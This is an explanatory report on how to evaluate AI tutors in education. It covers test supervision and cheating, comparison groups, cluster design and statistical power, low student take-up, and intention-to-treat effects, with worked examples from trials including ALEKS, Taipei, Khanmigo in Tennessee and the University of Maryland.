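None of these tests works if students can open a chatbot while they take it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference supervision makes, using data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. More than 400 US colleges use the ALEKS placement test to decide which mathematics course new students can take. Some students take the test under supervision and others at home.

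Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer. Getting help with a graph problem is harder because they have to read a plot and then move parts of it on the screen. The researchers compared the two by tracking how results on word problems changed relative to graph problems in the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release. For the scores, they used only questions that the platform had assigned at random, because questions it adapted to the student could have distorted the comparison.

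| Change on word problems, relative to graph problems | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each question | No detectable change | −11.6% |
| Odds of a correct answer | −25% | +85% |

Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A student who gets 80% of questions right has odds of 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by 25% gives 3 to 1, or 75% right, and raising them by 85% gives 7.4 to 1, or 88% right. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports a drop from about 80% to about 60% on supervised tests and equates it with the 25% fall in odds, but a drop that large would cut the odds by more than 60%.

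From the unsupervised scores alone, anyone would have concluded that students were getting better at word problems. The most likely explanation for the contrast is that many of them used AI during the test. This is strong evidence for supervising tests, even though Rismanchian and colleagues could not see what students did outside ALEKS.

The study is weaker evidence that AI made students learn less. The estimated fall in supervised odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The researchers also found that college students spent 27% less time practising word problems, but these were different students, so they could not check whether the people who rushed their practice were the ones who later did badly. The supervised and unsupervised test-takers may also have differed in other ways.

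Cheating can bias a trial's comparison as well as inflate its scores, because one group may cheat more than the other. This happened in Contractor and Reyes's trial, even with two supervisors in each room. On the first test, about 5% of students in the group without AI broke the rules, and the rate was 12.6 percentage points higher in the group that had been allowed AI during the lesson. Rule-breakers scored 17.4 points higher than other students. If cheating caused that whole gap, it accounted for about 0.126 × 17.4 = 2.2 points of the AI group's 6.7-point lead, or a third.

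## Choosing the comparison group and the number of learners

Students who do well on a supervised test after using an AI tutor might have done just as well without it. A trial measures the tutor only against the comparison condition, which is whatever the other learners did instead. The same tutor can therefore look useful in one trial and useless in another, even if its students learn the same amount in both.

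### Five comparison groups

| What the comparison group does | What a higher score in the tutor group would mean |
|---|---|
| No extra help or study | The tutor and the extra study time together taught something |
| Usual teaching | The tutor, as the school used it, worked better than what the school does now |
| The same materials for the same time, without AI | The AI added something to the materials |
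| An unrestricted chatbot | The tutor taught more than a chatbot that students can already get |
| A human tutor | The AI taught more than human tutors of that kind |

In the Turkish high-school experiment, students with the hint-giving tutor did better on the exam than students with the plain chatbot. A developer who compared only these two groups would have reported a benefit from the tutor. But students with only a textbook and notes did about as well as those with the tutor.

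Doing nothing is usually the easiest alternative for a tutor to beat, because an hour of almost any sensible exercise teaches more than an hour off. *StudentBench* had a group with no tutor but none that spent the hour on practice problems alone, so, as the paper acknowledges, it can't separate the benefit of talking to an AI tutor from the benefit of practice.

A comparison with usual teaching is more useful to a school deciding whether to buy an AI tutor. But the result may not apply to other schools, because usual teaching might mean an excellent teacher in one school and a worksheet in another.

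Giving both groups the same materials isolates what the AI adds. In their survey, Contractor and Reyes list a trial in a Chinese high school in which some physics students received recommended problems with AI hints and others received recommended problems without hints. Comparing these two groups would measure the effect of the hints. The survey leaves out the second group and compares the first with students who had no AI, which measures the combined effect of the problems and hints.

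A tie with human teachers can be good news, because an AI tutor is usually cheaper. But a trial can fail to detect a difference that exists. *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026) compares AI feedback with the feedback that educators normally gave. The two groups' final scores did not differ significantly after the researchers adjusted for the pretest (p = 0.34). However, the published statistics imply that the trial had just under 200 learners and that the true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.4 standard deviations.

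To show that two kinds of teaching are equivalent, researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference they would treat as unimportant, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. With a limit of 0.1 standard deviations, they would need about 3,400 learners for an 80% chance of success, even if the true difference were zero and they assigned learners individually. Adjusting for a good pretest would reduce that number.

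### Is it the medium or the method?

Long before chatbots, researchers argued about what such comparisons prove. In 1983, the educational psychologist Richard Clark reviewed studies that compared teaching media and concluded that media are "mere vehicles that deliver instruction" and affect learning no more than a grocery truck affects nutrition. On this view, if students learned more with a computer than with a book, the computer lesson must have had a better teaching method or different content. The textbook chapter *The "Media Debate"* quotes a 1994 passage in which Clark accepted that media affect the cost and speed of learning.

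Kozma (1994), in *Will Media Influence Learning?*, replied that the truck is a poor comparison because students build knowledge by working with a medium rather than simply receiving a lesson through it, so what the medium lets them do matters. One of his examples was ThinkerTools, a program in which students push a dot around a screen with a joystick and see how forces change its motion. After two months of daily lessons with it, 42 sixth-graders predicted the effects of forces better than high-school students about six years older who had learned mechanics from a textbook.

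Kozma's examples do not settle the dispute. The high-school students differed from the ThinkerTools students in their lessons as well as their medium. The ThinkerTools students also beat other sixth-graders at their school, but those sixth-graders had spent the two months on a unit about inventions. In Kozma's other main example, two groups watched the same video story about a boat trip. One group then solved the problems in the story, and the other practised similar problems separately from it. On a new video problem, the first group averaged 58% and the second 29%. Both groups had the video, so this result is better evidence for Clark's view, that the method matters, than for Kozma's.

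To find out whether AI itself causes a gain, researchers have to match the groups on anything else that could cause it:

- **Time.** If the tutor group studies for 60 minutes and the other group for 40, the extra 20 minutes may explain the gain.
- **Practice.** If only the tutor group practises questions like those on the test, a worksheet of the same questions might have worked as well.
- **Feedback.** If the tutor marks answers at once and the other group waits a week, an answer key might have closed the gap.

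Few of the ChatGPT studies that Lawson and colleagues audited clearly met this standard.

Perfect matching can also remove the reason for using AI. An AI tutor can answer a student's own question at eleven at night, which an answer key can't do and few schools could pay a person to do. If researchers gave the comparison group equally good answers from human tutors, they might find no difference even if the AI tutor was worth having. It is more useful for a school to compare the AI tutor with whatever it could realistically do instead.

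### Different ways of giving students AI

Researchers can also give the same AI to several groups and vary how they use it. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students in Berlin had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. One group had only the text. A second could also question a GPT-4-based tutor throughout, and a third had to read for ten minutes before the tutor became available. Everyone then answered 25 multiple-choice questions without the text or the tutor, and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

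| Group | Students | Effect compared with text only (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 112 | | |
| Tutor throughout | 102 | +0.34 | +0.11 to +0.56 |
| Tutor after ten minutes | 120 | +0.13 | −0.11 to +0.37 |

The researchers predicted that students who read first would do better than students with free access, but those who read first did 0.21 standard deviations worse. In the abstract, the researchers call this gap significant, but its p-value is 0.066, so the evidence that making students wait did harm is weak.

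Students with free access still read for nearly six minutes on average before writing to the tutor. Fischer and colleagues suggest that these students could clear up confusion as it arose, while those who had to wait saved up their questions and asked them in a burst. That is plausible, but the two groups sent similar numbers of messages (6.1 and 7.0 on average). Students with free access sent fewer per minute largely because they had ten more minutes with the tutor.

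The evidence that free access beat the text alone is stronger, and the groups had exactly the same amount of time. But nobody could take notes or highlight, so the text-only group could do little except reread. Students who could make notes or test themselves might have scored higher. The test came straight afterwards, so the trial did not measure retention.

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer trial in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Students at ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month Python programming course. They all had the same video lessons and the same chatbot, which was told not to give away answers until a student had made a real effort. Only the order of the practice problems differed.

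Half of the students got problems that went from easy to hard within each unit. For the others, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem. To estimate how well a student had mastered the unit, it used the number of serious attempts they needed and the quality of their chatbot conversations, both judged by a language model. At the end, everyone took a two-hour handwritten exam with no digital devices.

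Among the 770 students in the main analysis, those with the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than those with the fixed order (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.28). Chung and colleagues write that this equals six to nine months of schooling by some estimates, but the whole course lasted five months and the estimates do not come from Python courses. The gain was about 3.5 marks out of 100 on the exam, where students with the fixed order averaged about 32.

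The trial tests whether adaptive ordering beats a sensible fixed order. It can't show whether the chatbot helped, because both groups had it. A sensible fixed order is harder to beat than the comparisons in many earlier studies. Chung and colleagues list 12 earlier evaluations that compared adaptive ordering with a random order, and eight of them found a significant benefit, at least under some conditions. None of the four that used a rising or "spiral" order of difficulty found a significant benefit, although these were small, with 69 to 212 students.

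The two groups in Taipei completed almost the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time on them and made more attempts. In a statistical analysis, this extra effort accounted for nearly all of the gain. Chung and colleagues caution that they did not assign effort at random, so the analysis may not show what caused the gain. If a school wants to know whether adaptive ordering helps in normal use, the extra effort is part of the benefit. To find out whether an hour of adaptive practice teaches more than an hour of fixed practice, researchers would have to hold time constant.

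The adaptive group also got harder problems on average. Chung and colleagues argue that difficulty alone does not explain the gain, but their evidence comes from 28 students in a pilot study, which is too few to rule out that explanation.

### Assigning students, classes or schools

Chung and colleagues assigned students individually, so every school had students in both groups. This gives the most precise result for a given number of students. But classmates can share what a tutor tells them, and a teacher who sees the tutor's explanations may start using them with everyone.

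Assigning whole classes, as in the Turkish trial, reduces this mixing and is easier for teachers to manage. Teachers can still share ideas with colleagues in the same school, which assigning whole schools would prevent. But with only ten schools, researchers would be comparing five with five, and one unusually good school could determine the result.

Some tools call for a different unit of assignment. Wang and colleagues assigned tutors, because tutors need training to use Tutor CoPilot. Google and Eedi's trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, randomly assigned students in the tutoring group to a human tutor or supervised LearnLM at the start of each chat. As with Tutor CoPilot, the same student could be in both conditions, so the trial could not compare the conditions on end-of-year exam results.

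None of these methods stops students in the comparison group from using their own chatbots. The drop in study time that Rismanchian and colleagues measured on word problems suggests that a group studying at home "without AI" may be using it a lot.

A study can miss a real effect if students in the comparison group get similar help elsewhere, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a tutor raises scores by 0.30 standard deviations, but 40% of the comparison group get equally good help from a chatbot at home. The measured difference is then 0.30 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18. Detecting a difference of 0.18 as reliably as one of 0.30 would take about 2.8 times as many students.

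Contamination can also make an ineffective tutor seem effective. If the chatbot instead lowers scores by 0.20 standard deviations for the 40% of comparison students who use it at home, the comparison group's average falls by 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 standard deviations. A tutor with no effect would then seem to raise scores by 0.08, as long as its own students did not also use the chatbot.

Fischer and colleagues avoided the problem by running the experiment in a laboratory and blocking other websites. Researchers can rarely do that in a long school trial, but they can ask students in both groups what else they used. They can also describe the comparison as usual study, including any AI the students already use. That may be the comparison a school cares about, although usual study will change as chatbots change. Students in the tutor group can also depart from the plan by not using the tutor.

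### Dropout and changes of plan

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but students who leave can make them different by the end. Equal dropout rates reduce this risk but don't remove it. Suppose 9% of each group misses the exam. If the missing students would have scored half a standard deviation below their group's average in the tutor group, and half a standard deviation above it in the comparison group, the tutor's effect would look about 0.09 standard deviations too large. This case is extreme, but the error would be more than half the size of the effect in Taipei.

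Of the 1,047 students who enrolled there, 94 had no exam score because they had dropped out or could not attend. Chung and colleagues also excluded 29 students flagged for cheating, all in one classroom, and 154 final-year students. In total they excluded similar shares of the two groups, 26.7% of the fixed-order group and 26.2% of the adaptive group.

The exclusion of the 154 final-year students matters most. Their course was faster, and technical delays kept the adaptive algorithm from working for about the first half of it, so there was good reason to expect little benefit. But the exclusion was not in the trial's preregistration, a dated public record of what researchers plan to measure and how they will analyse it. Including these students lowers the estimated effect to 0.11, which is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

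Both figures are useful. The 0.15 estimates the effect of adaptive ordering when it worked throughout the course. The 0.11 is closer to what a city might get when it introduces a new system, since technical delays are common.

Without preregistration, researchers can try several outcomes or exclusion rules and report the one that looks best, sometimes without realising how much this favours their tutor. With preregistration, they can still change their plans, but readers can see the changes. The Taipei record also listed a university trial, which Chung and colleagues did not report because delays had stopped the system from working properly. In the Berlin trial, preregistration shows that the researchers did not favour free access from the start, because they had publicly predicted the opposite.

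### How many learners a trial needs

Students in the same class have the same teacher and often similar backgrounds, so their scores tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. An intraclass correlation of 0.15 means that 15% of the variation is between classes and the rest is between students in the same class.

Suppose that a trial has 40 classes of 25 students and assigns 20 classes to a tutor. If the standard deviation of scores is 1, the variance of a class average is

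0.15 + 0.85 / 25 = 0.184

If the 25 students were unrelated, it would be only 1 / 25 = 0.04. The ratio of the two, 0.184 / 0.04 = 4.6, is the design effect. The general formula, for classes of m students and an intraclass correlation of ρ (rho), gives the same answer:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6

The trial's 1,000 students therefore carry as much information as 1,000 / 4.6, or about 217, students assigned individually.

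Researchers next calculate the smallest effect that the trial could reliably detect. They usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For a standard two-sided test, the true effect must then be about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the power). With 20 classes in each group, the standard error is √(0.184/20 + 0.184/20) = 0.136, so the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.136 = 0.38 standard deviations.

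The same calculation shows how much the figures depend on which unit researchers assign and where they add students. The figures don't account for pretests, and they assume an intraclass correlation of 0.10 for schools.

| Design | Students | Equivalent number of independent students | Smallest detectable effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students assigned individually | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.18 |
| 40 classes of 25 | 1,000 | 217 | 0.38 |
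| 40 classes of 50 | 2,000 | 240 | 0.36 |
| 80 classes of 25 | 2,000 | 435 | 0.27 |
| 10 schools of 100 | 1,000 | 92 | 0.58 |

Doubling the number of classes helps much more than doubling the size of each class, which hardly helps. The figure for ten schools is optimistic because the multiplier should be larger than 2.8 with so few schools.

Most effects on unassisted tests in the trials described so far are smaller than 0.38:

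| Trial and condition | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Cover-letter practice with AI, a day later | +0.41 |
| Fischer and colleagues, tutor throughout | +0.34 |
| Contractor and Reyes, a week later | +0.27 |
| Chung and colleagues, adaptive order | +0.15 |
| Liu and colleagues, second fractions experiment | −0.20 |
| Turkish classrooms, plain chatbot | About −0.2 |

A trial with 40 classes would probably miss most of these effects. A pretest that explained half of the variation, both between and within classes, would lower the smallest detectable effect from 0.38 to 0.27. The trial could then detect an effect like the one Contractor and Reyes found, but not one like the effect in Taipei. To detect an effect of 0.15 reliably, researchers would need about 256 classes without a pretest or 128 with such a pretest.

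These numbers depend heavily on how much classes differ from each other. The Turkish trial had only about fifty classes, yet its confidence interval for the hint-giving tutor was narrow enough to imply a smallest detectable effect of about 0.14. This is probably partly because the school assigned most students to classes at random, which made the classes more alike than usual, and partly because the researchers tested each class four times.

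Even the Taipei trial was small for the effect it found. Its standard error was 0.067, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.19 or more. If the true effect is 0.15, a trial of that size would reach significance about 61% of the time, mostly when the estimate happened to be too high. A repeat may therefore find a smaller gain, and a non-significant result would not by itself show that adaptive ordering doesn't work.

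## Trials in schools and universities: access, use and results

A tutor that teaches well can still do little for a school if students rarely use it. Susanna Loeb, who directs a tutoring research centre at Stanford University, says in LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (2026) that the biggest finding about AI tutors so far is that very few of the people offered one use it.

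The centre studied an AI reading tutor in two school districts with many poor families. Children were supposed to use it for two 30-minute sessions a week, but they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and about five in the other, according to LA School Report. Robinson, one of the researchers, says in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that use never came close to the amount needed to test whether the tutor works.

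A typical simulated learner can't reveal this problem, because it answers every message and so its take-up is 100% however dull the tutor is.

### The effect of the offer and the effect on users

The intention-to-treat effect is averaged over everyone who was offered the tutor, including people who never opened it. The effect on users is how much higher the people who used the tutor scored than they would have scored without it.

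Suppose a school offers a tutor to a random half of its students. Only 20% of them use it, and at the end of the year the half with the offer scores 0.03 standard deviations higher on average. If the offer makes no difference to students who don't use the tutor, the users must account for the whole gain:

effect on users = intention-to-treat effect ÷ take-up = 0.03 ÷ 0.20 = 0.15

For every 100 students offered the tutor, the total gain is 100 × 0.03 = 3 standard deviations. Divided among the 20 who used it, that is 0.15 standard deviations each.

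The calculation is valid only if offering the tutor affects scores through its use alone. If teachers in the tutor group also planned better lessons, and this raised each non-user's score by 0.02 standard deviations, the 80 non-users would account for 1.6 of the 3 standard deviations. If the better lessons helped users by the same amount, the tutor itself would have raised each user's score by only 0.05.

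Dividing the effect of offering a tutor by the take-up rate gives an estimate of the effect on users, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger. At 20% take-up, a confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.09 for the offer becomes −0.15 to 0.45 for users. Trials with low take-up therefore need many more students. With students assigned individually and no pretest, a trial needs about 1,400 students to reliably detect an effect of 0.15 on users if everyone in the tutor group uses the tutor, and about 35,000 if only 20% do.

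Students who choose to practise with a tutor may be keener or more able to begin with, so comparing them with students who used it less doesn't isolate the tutor's effect. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor, among 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Accelerate, the research organisation that commissioned the study, equated this with about three extra months of learning. As Barshay points out, the study can't show that Goblins caused the gain.

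Half of the Arizona students reached two problems a week, but only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation for educational software. Researchers call this the "five-percent problem" because only about 5% of students use a program as much as its makers advise. A company can make almost any program look good by reporting results only for these students.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

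*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial designed to remove the usual obstacles to take-up. It took place in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where the district schedules daily small-group remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes for students who are behind in mathematics.

In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend the sessions on Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The platform chose exercises at the right level for each student based on their latest results on MAP, the standardised test described earlier. Khanmigo gave hints and asked questions in a chat window beside the exercises, but did not supply answers. The other grades continued with their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software.

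The sessions got students to practise. Those in the Khanmigo grades averaged about 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy, and those still attending remedial sessions in the second year averaged about 45. But students talked to Khanmigo much less than the researchers had hoped. Of the 563 students with message records in the second year, 96% wrote to it at least once, but the median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake.

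Many of the messages contained little mathematics:

| Kind of message to Khanmigo | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answer to one of its questions, with no explanation | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt, such as a request to check an answer | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-topic, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

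The messages in the first row may show cooperation rather than boredom. Khanmigo teaches by asking questions, so a student who replies "48" is answering as asked. Oreopoulos and Low acknowledge that they can't tell minimal effort from cooperation in these messages. Students wrote to Khanmigo in a minority of the sessions where they made mistakes, and when they did, they sent a median of three messages.

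The trial found small gains on MAP. The confidence intervals below are approximate.

| School year | Effect of assignment to Khan Academy with Khanmigo (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | +0.02 | −0.05 to +0.09 |
| 2025–26 | +0.08 | 0.00 to +0.17 |
| Both years combined | +0.06 | −0.01 to +0.13 |

Results looked better in the second year, when students also practised more, but the difference between the years could easily be due to chance. A separate analysis of gains within each school term, which uses more of the data, found an average effect of 0.04 per term. This effect is statistically significant by the usual calculation but just misses significance (p = 0.051) under a method that allows for the fairly small number of grades assigned.

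These are intention-to-treat effects, meaning that Oreopoulos and Low included everyone who had ever started. Students leave remedial sessions when their scores rise far enough, and by the last term about 40% of the students in the analysis were no longer scheduled for them. If the program works, it lifts some students over the threshold, so analyzing only those who remained would drop some of the students it had helped most.

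They also estimated the effect of a full year in the sessions. In the second year, students in the Khanmigo grades spent about 60% of their terms in the remedial program, so dividing 0.084 by 0.6 gives the 0.14 standard deviations in the paper's abstract. This figure adjusts for time in the program but not for use of Khanmigo, so a student who attended every session and never wrote to the tutor counts as a full participant.

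#### What caused the gain

The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so it can't isolate the AI's contribution. Oreopoulos and Low think most of the gain came from practice at the right level. Their main evidence is that students gained about 0.007 standard deviations per hour of practice. Eames and colleagues had earlier studied Khan Academy without Khanmigo and found gains of about 0.005 per hour in the average classroom and 0.009 in classrooms where students mastered the most skills for the amount they practiced.

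The comparison shows that the result could have occurred without help from the AI, but it can't rule out a modest contribution. The estimate of 0.007 is imprecise. It is also above the average for ordinary classrooms, even though Eames and colleagues found that weaker students gained less per hour than others. Closer supervision or Khanmigo might explain the higher estimate.

Oreopoulos and Low also found that, among students with Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills per week improved more. Chatting more was not associated with greater improvement once the analysis accounted for skills mastered. This second finding is weaker evidence against Khanmigo than it looks, because if Khanmigo works by helping students master skills, an analysis that holds mastery constant will hide its effect.

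Dividing the gain by use of the tutor would not isolate the effect of the chats, because assignment also changed how students practised, and this affected their scores too. The same calculation as in the invented example gives 0.04 standard deviations for each weekly chat, which Oreopoulos and Low consider implausible as the effect of a single conversation.

#### Why students rarely asked for help

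Oreopoulos and Low attribute the low use mainly to students' motivation. Asking for help takes effort now for an uncertain benefit later, and struggling students are the least likely to ask unprompted. In January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo to open by itself shortly after the page loaded, but the share of sessions in which students wrote to it did not detectably change. This is some evidence that the interface was not the main obstacle.

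Motivation may not be the whole explanation, though. Khan Academy's leaders have said that students often struggled to put their questions into words, which takes skill as well as motivation. Incentives probably matter too. In the Turkish classrooms, practice counted towards students' grades, and the hint-giving tutor more than doubled their practice scores, so they must have used it a lot. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to join in practice without waiting for students to ask, but the change came too late for the trial.

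The program may still be worth buying. Khan Academy with Khanmigo cost about $15 per student per year, since the schools were already staffing the sessions. Intensive human tutoring typically raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations a year but costs several thousand dollars per student. The researchers also plan to report results on Tennessee's state test. Those results will be a useful check because Khan Academy used students' MAP results to choose their exercises, so the practice may have prepared them better for MAP than for other tests.

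### A university chatbot that few students opened

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025, with 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would add an AI assistant to the course website. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor selected. It answered questions directly by default, but instructors could switch it to a tutoring mode that guided students towards the answer.

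The clearest results come from comparing sections of the same course:

| Outcome | Effect of access to the assistant (SD) |
|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 |
| Views of course pages | −0.37 |
| Days active on the course website | −0.51 |
| Recorded participation (discussion posts, assignments and quizzes) | −0.90 |

A fall of 0.37 would take a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college as for other students. A later version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports an estimated fall in grades of 0.29 across all courses, which was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

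The researchers suggest that the assistant may have displaced other ways of learning. Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of their requests, and for feedback on their own work in 0.7%. Students who used the assistant were more likely than non-users in the same classes to say they now asked their instructor fewer questions.

In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) argues that the trial's data don't support the paper's main claims. Only about 15% of students with access used the assistant, and about 40% of those had just one session. Most of the use came from one or two science and technology courses. Only two instructors ended the term with the tutoring mode on, so Bartanen doubts that the trial tested tutoring at all. Bartanen would have expected so little use to have no effect, and thinks readers could reasonably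 dismiss the findings for that reason alone.

The formula for the effect on users shows how serious this objection is. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, the fall across all courses implies an effect on users of

−0.29 ÷ 0.15 = −1.9 standard deviations

An effect that large would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 3rd, often after a single session. Even the unrestricted chatbot in the Turkish trial lowered exam scores by only about 0.2, and students could use it during every practice period. So either access also harmed students who never opened the assistant, or something else lowered the grades.

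Access could have harmed even students who didn't use the assistant. Its official status might have led them to think that using AI for coursework was acceptable, and so to turn to ChatGPT. Instructors might also have changed their teaching because they expected the assistant to answer questions. If so, the intention-to-treat effect is still a valid measure of what offering the assistant did, but a poor measure of what students learn from an AI tutor.

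Chance differences between instructors could also explain the result. The trial had thousands of students but assigned only 30 instructors, and some instructors grade more strictly than others. As a rough illustration, suppose that differences between instructors account for 15% of the variation in grades. With 15 instructors in each group and about 79 students each, the standard error is then 0.15 standard deviations, so a gap of 0.29 is only about two standard errors. Comparing instructors of the same course removes some of this noise but leaves fewer instructors to compare.

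#### Whether grades measure learning

A final grade is a poor substitute for an unassisted test. It usually combines exams with homework, which students may do with AI, and sometimes includes marks for participation. Students who post less in discussions could then get lower grades even if they understand the subject just as well. Grading on a curve, where a fixed share of students gets each grade, can also hide a real change in what the class has learned.

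The instructors also knew whether their section had the assistant. An instructor who suspected students of using it on homework might have marked more harshly or set harder exams. The participation figures also depend on the instructors, who decide how many quizzes and discussions to put online. With so few instructors, a handful who set fewer online activities could make it look as if their students had stopped taking part.

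The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that making this assistant available did not noticeably help, and weak evidence that it lowered grades. It is not evidence that AI tutoring harms learning. To test that, researchers would need to give all sections of a course the same supervised exam, marked by people who don't know which students had the assistant, and get many more students to use the tutoring mode.

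In another university trial, reported in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* (2026), an AI tutor that also drew on course materials did not significantly help or harm performance in an introductory marketing course. Students who used it more did no better than those who used it less.

### Adding human tutors

If students don't use an AI tutor on their own, a person might persuade them to use it. Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested this with 635 students in grades 5 to 8 at one US middle school, in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*. Their "AI tutor" was IXL, a program that adapts mathematics exercises to each student, not a chatbot.

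In the autumn, students used IXL without tutors. In the spring, university students tutored them by video twice a week while they worked. Students who had scored below their grade's median on the previous year's state test got a tutor who checked on them regularly and was responsible for about four students. Those at or above the median shared one tutor among about ten and got help only if they asked for it.

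The researchers focused on the 287 students closest to the median. After the tutors arrived, these students spent 25% more time practising and became proficient in 36% more skills. Their progress on MAP rose from about 1.3 times the national norm to about 1.9 times. This is a rise of 61 percentage points of expected growth, or just under half, though the paper calls it a 61% improvement. Among all students, the rise was 26 percentage points and could have been due to chance (p = 0.086).

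This is a quasi-experiment, meaning that the researchers estimated a causal effect without assigning people at random. They combined a comparison of each student's progress before and after the human tutors arrived with a comparison of students just below and just above the median cutoff. Students near the cutoff are likely to be similar, so if the two groups' progress differed in the spring but not in the autumn, the different kinds of tutoring probably caused the difference. Gurung and colleagues found no significant difference at the cutoff, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that the two kinds of tutoring work equally well.

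Only the before-and-after comparison addresses whether human tutors help, and it is much weaker evidence than a trial. No students continued with IXL alone in the spring, so the researchers can't rule out the effects of other changes between the terms, such as new topics in class or preparation for the state test. They used national norms to adjust for how much students usually progress at each time of year, but the norms can't show how students at this school would have progressed without human tutors.

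The winter test creates another problem because it ended the first period and began the second. If students did badly that day for some passing reason, their autumn progress would look too low and their spring progress too high. This may have happened in fifth grade, where the published average rose from 218 to 231 between winter and spring, more than three times the expected 4 points. The sixth-grade average rose by 3 points, less than expected. The human tutors worked with both grades, so they don't easily explain such a large difference between them.

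Randomised trials of human support have had mixed results. Oreopoulos and Low report that in the trials of the AI reading tutor, human tutors got children to use it more but did not raise their achievement. Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* draws the same conclusion about human oversight in general. Gurung and colleagues, however, cite a year-long trial by Bhatt and colleagues in which students alternated between a human tutor and computer practice. Their test scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations more than those of students taught as usual, close to the 0.26 that an earlier trial found for daily human tutoring, and at about 30% lower cost. These students had a human tutor for half of their sessions, which is far more support than occasional encouragement to use a program.

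### When the maker runs the trial

AI companies have begun to evaluate their own products. In the commentary that the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) republished, Ben Williamson writes that Google is running randomised trials of its Gemini-based tutors in schools in Sierra Leone and the UK, and that OpenAI has developed a "measurement suite" for the learning outcomes of ChatGPT's Study Mode. He worries that academic research on AI in education has become so unreliable that big technology companies, helped by their marketing departments, will replace it as the main source of trusted evidence.

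The worry is reasonable even if the companies report every number honestly, because whoever designs a trial chooses the comparison condition, the test and when to give it. A company also has a reason to delay publishing a disappointing result.

But academics would struggle to run these trials without the companies. Detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations can take more than a hundred classes, and low take-up can multiply that number many times over. Few university researchers can pay for trials that large, while Google and OpenAI easily could. Companies also hold the message records that show whether students used the tutor. Without Khan Academy's records, Oreopoulos and Low could have reported a small gain from "AI tutoring" and never discovered how little tutoring took place.

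Research councils, a foundation and the research centre J-PAL paid for the trial, and Khan Academy supplied data and technical guidance. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, stresses in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that the organisation did not design or run the study. He calls the 0.14 for a full year of participation "the number I want to anchor on". That figure is in the paper, but a school deciding whether to buy the program should expect something closer to the 0.06 to 0.08 for everyone assigned to it.

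A stake in the product does not always lead to a flattering result, either. The University of Maryland built the assistant in its trial, and the researchers published a result that made the assistant look harmful. Barshay reports that the university's provost, a co-author of the paper, asked for the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. Google's LearnLM team reported that LearnLM's apparent lead over human tutors in its UK trial with Eedi could have been due to chance.

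Schools can judge a company's trial by the same standards as any other trial. The most useful safeguards are preregistration, a supervised test that the company did not write, and a contract that lets outside researchers publish the intention-to-treat effect whatever it turns out to be. The company should also publish how much students used the tutor, since a school can't expect its own students to be more motivated than those in the trial.
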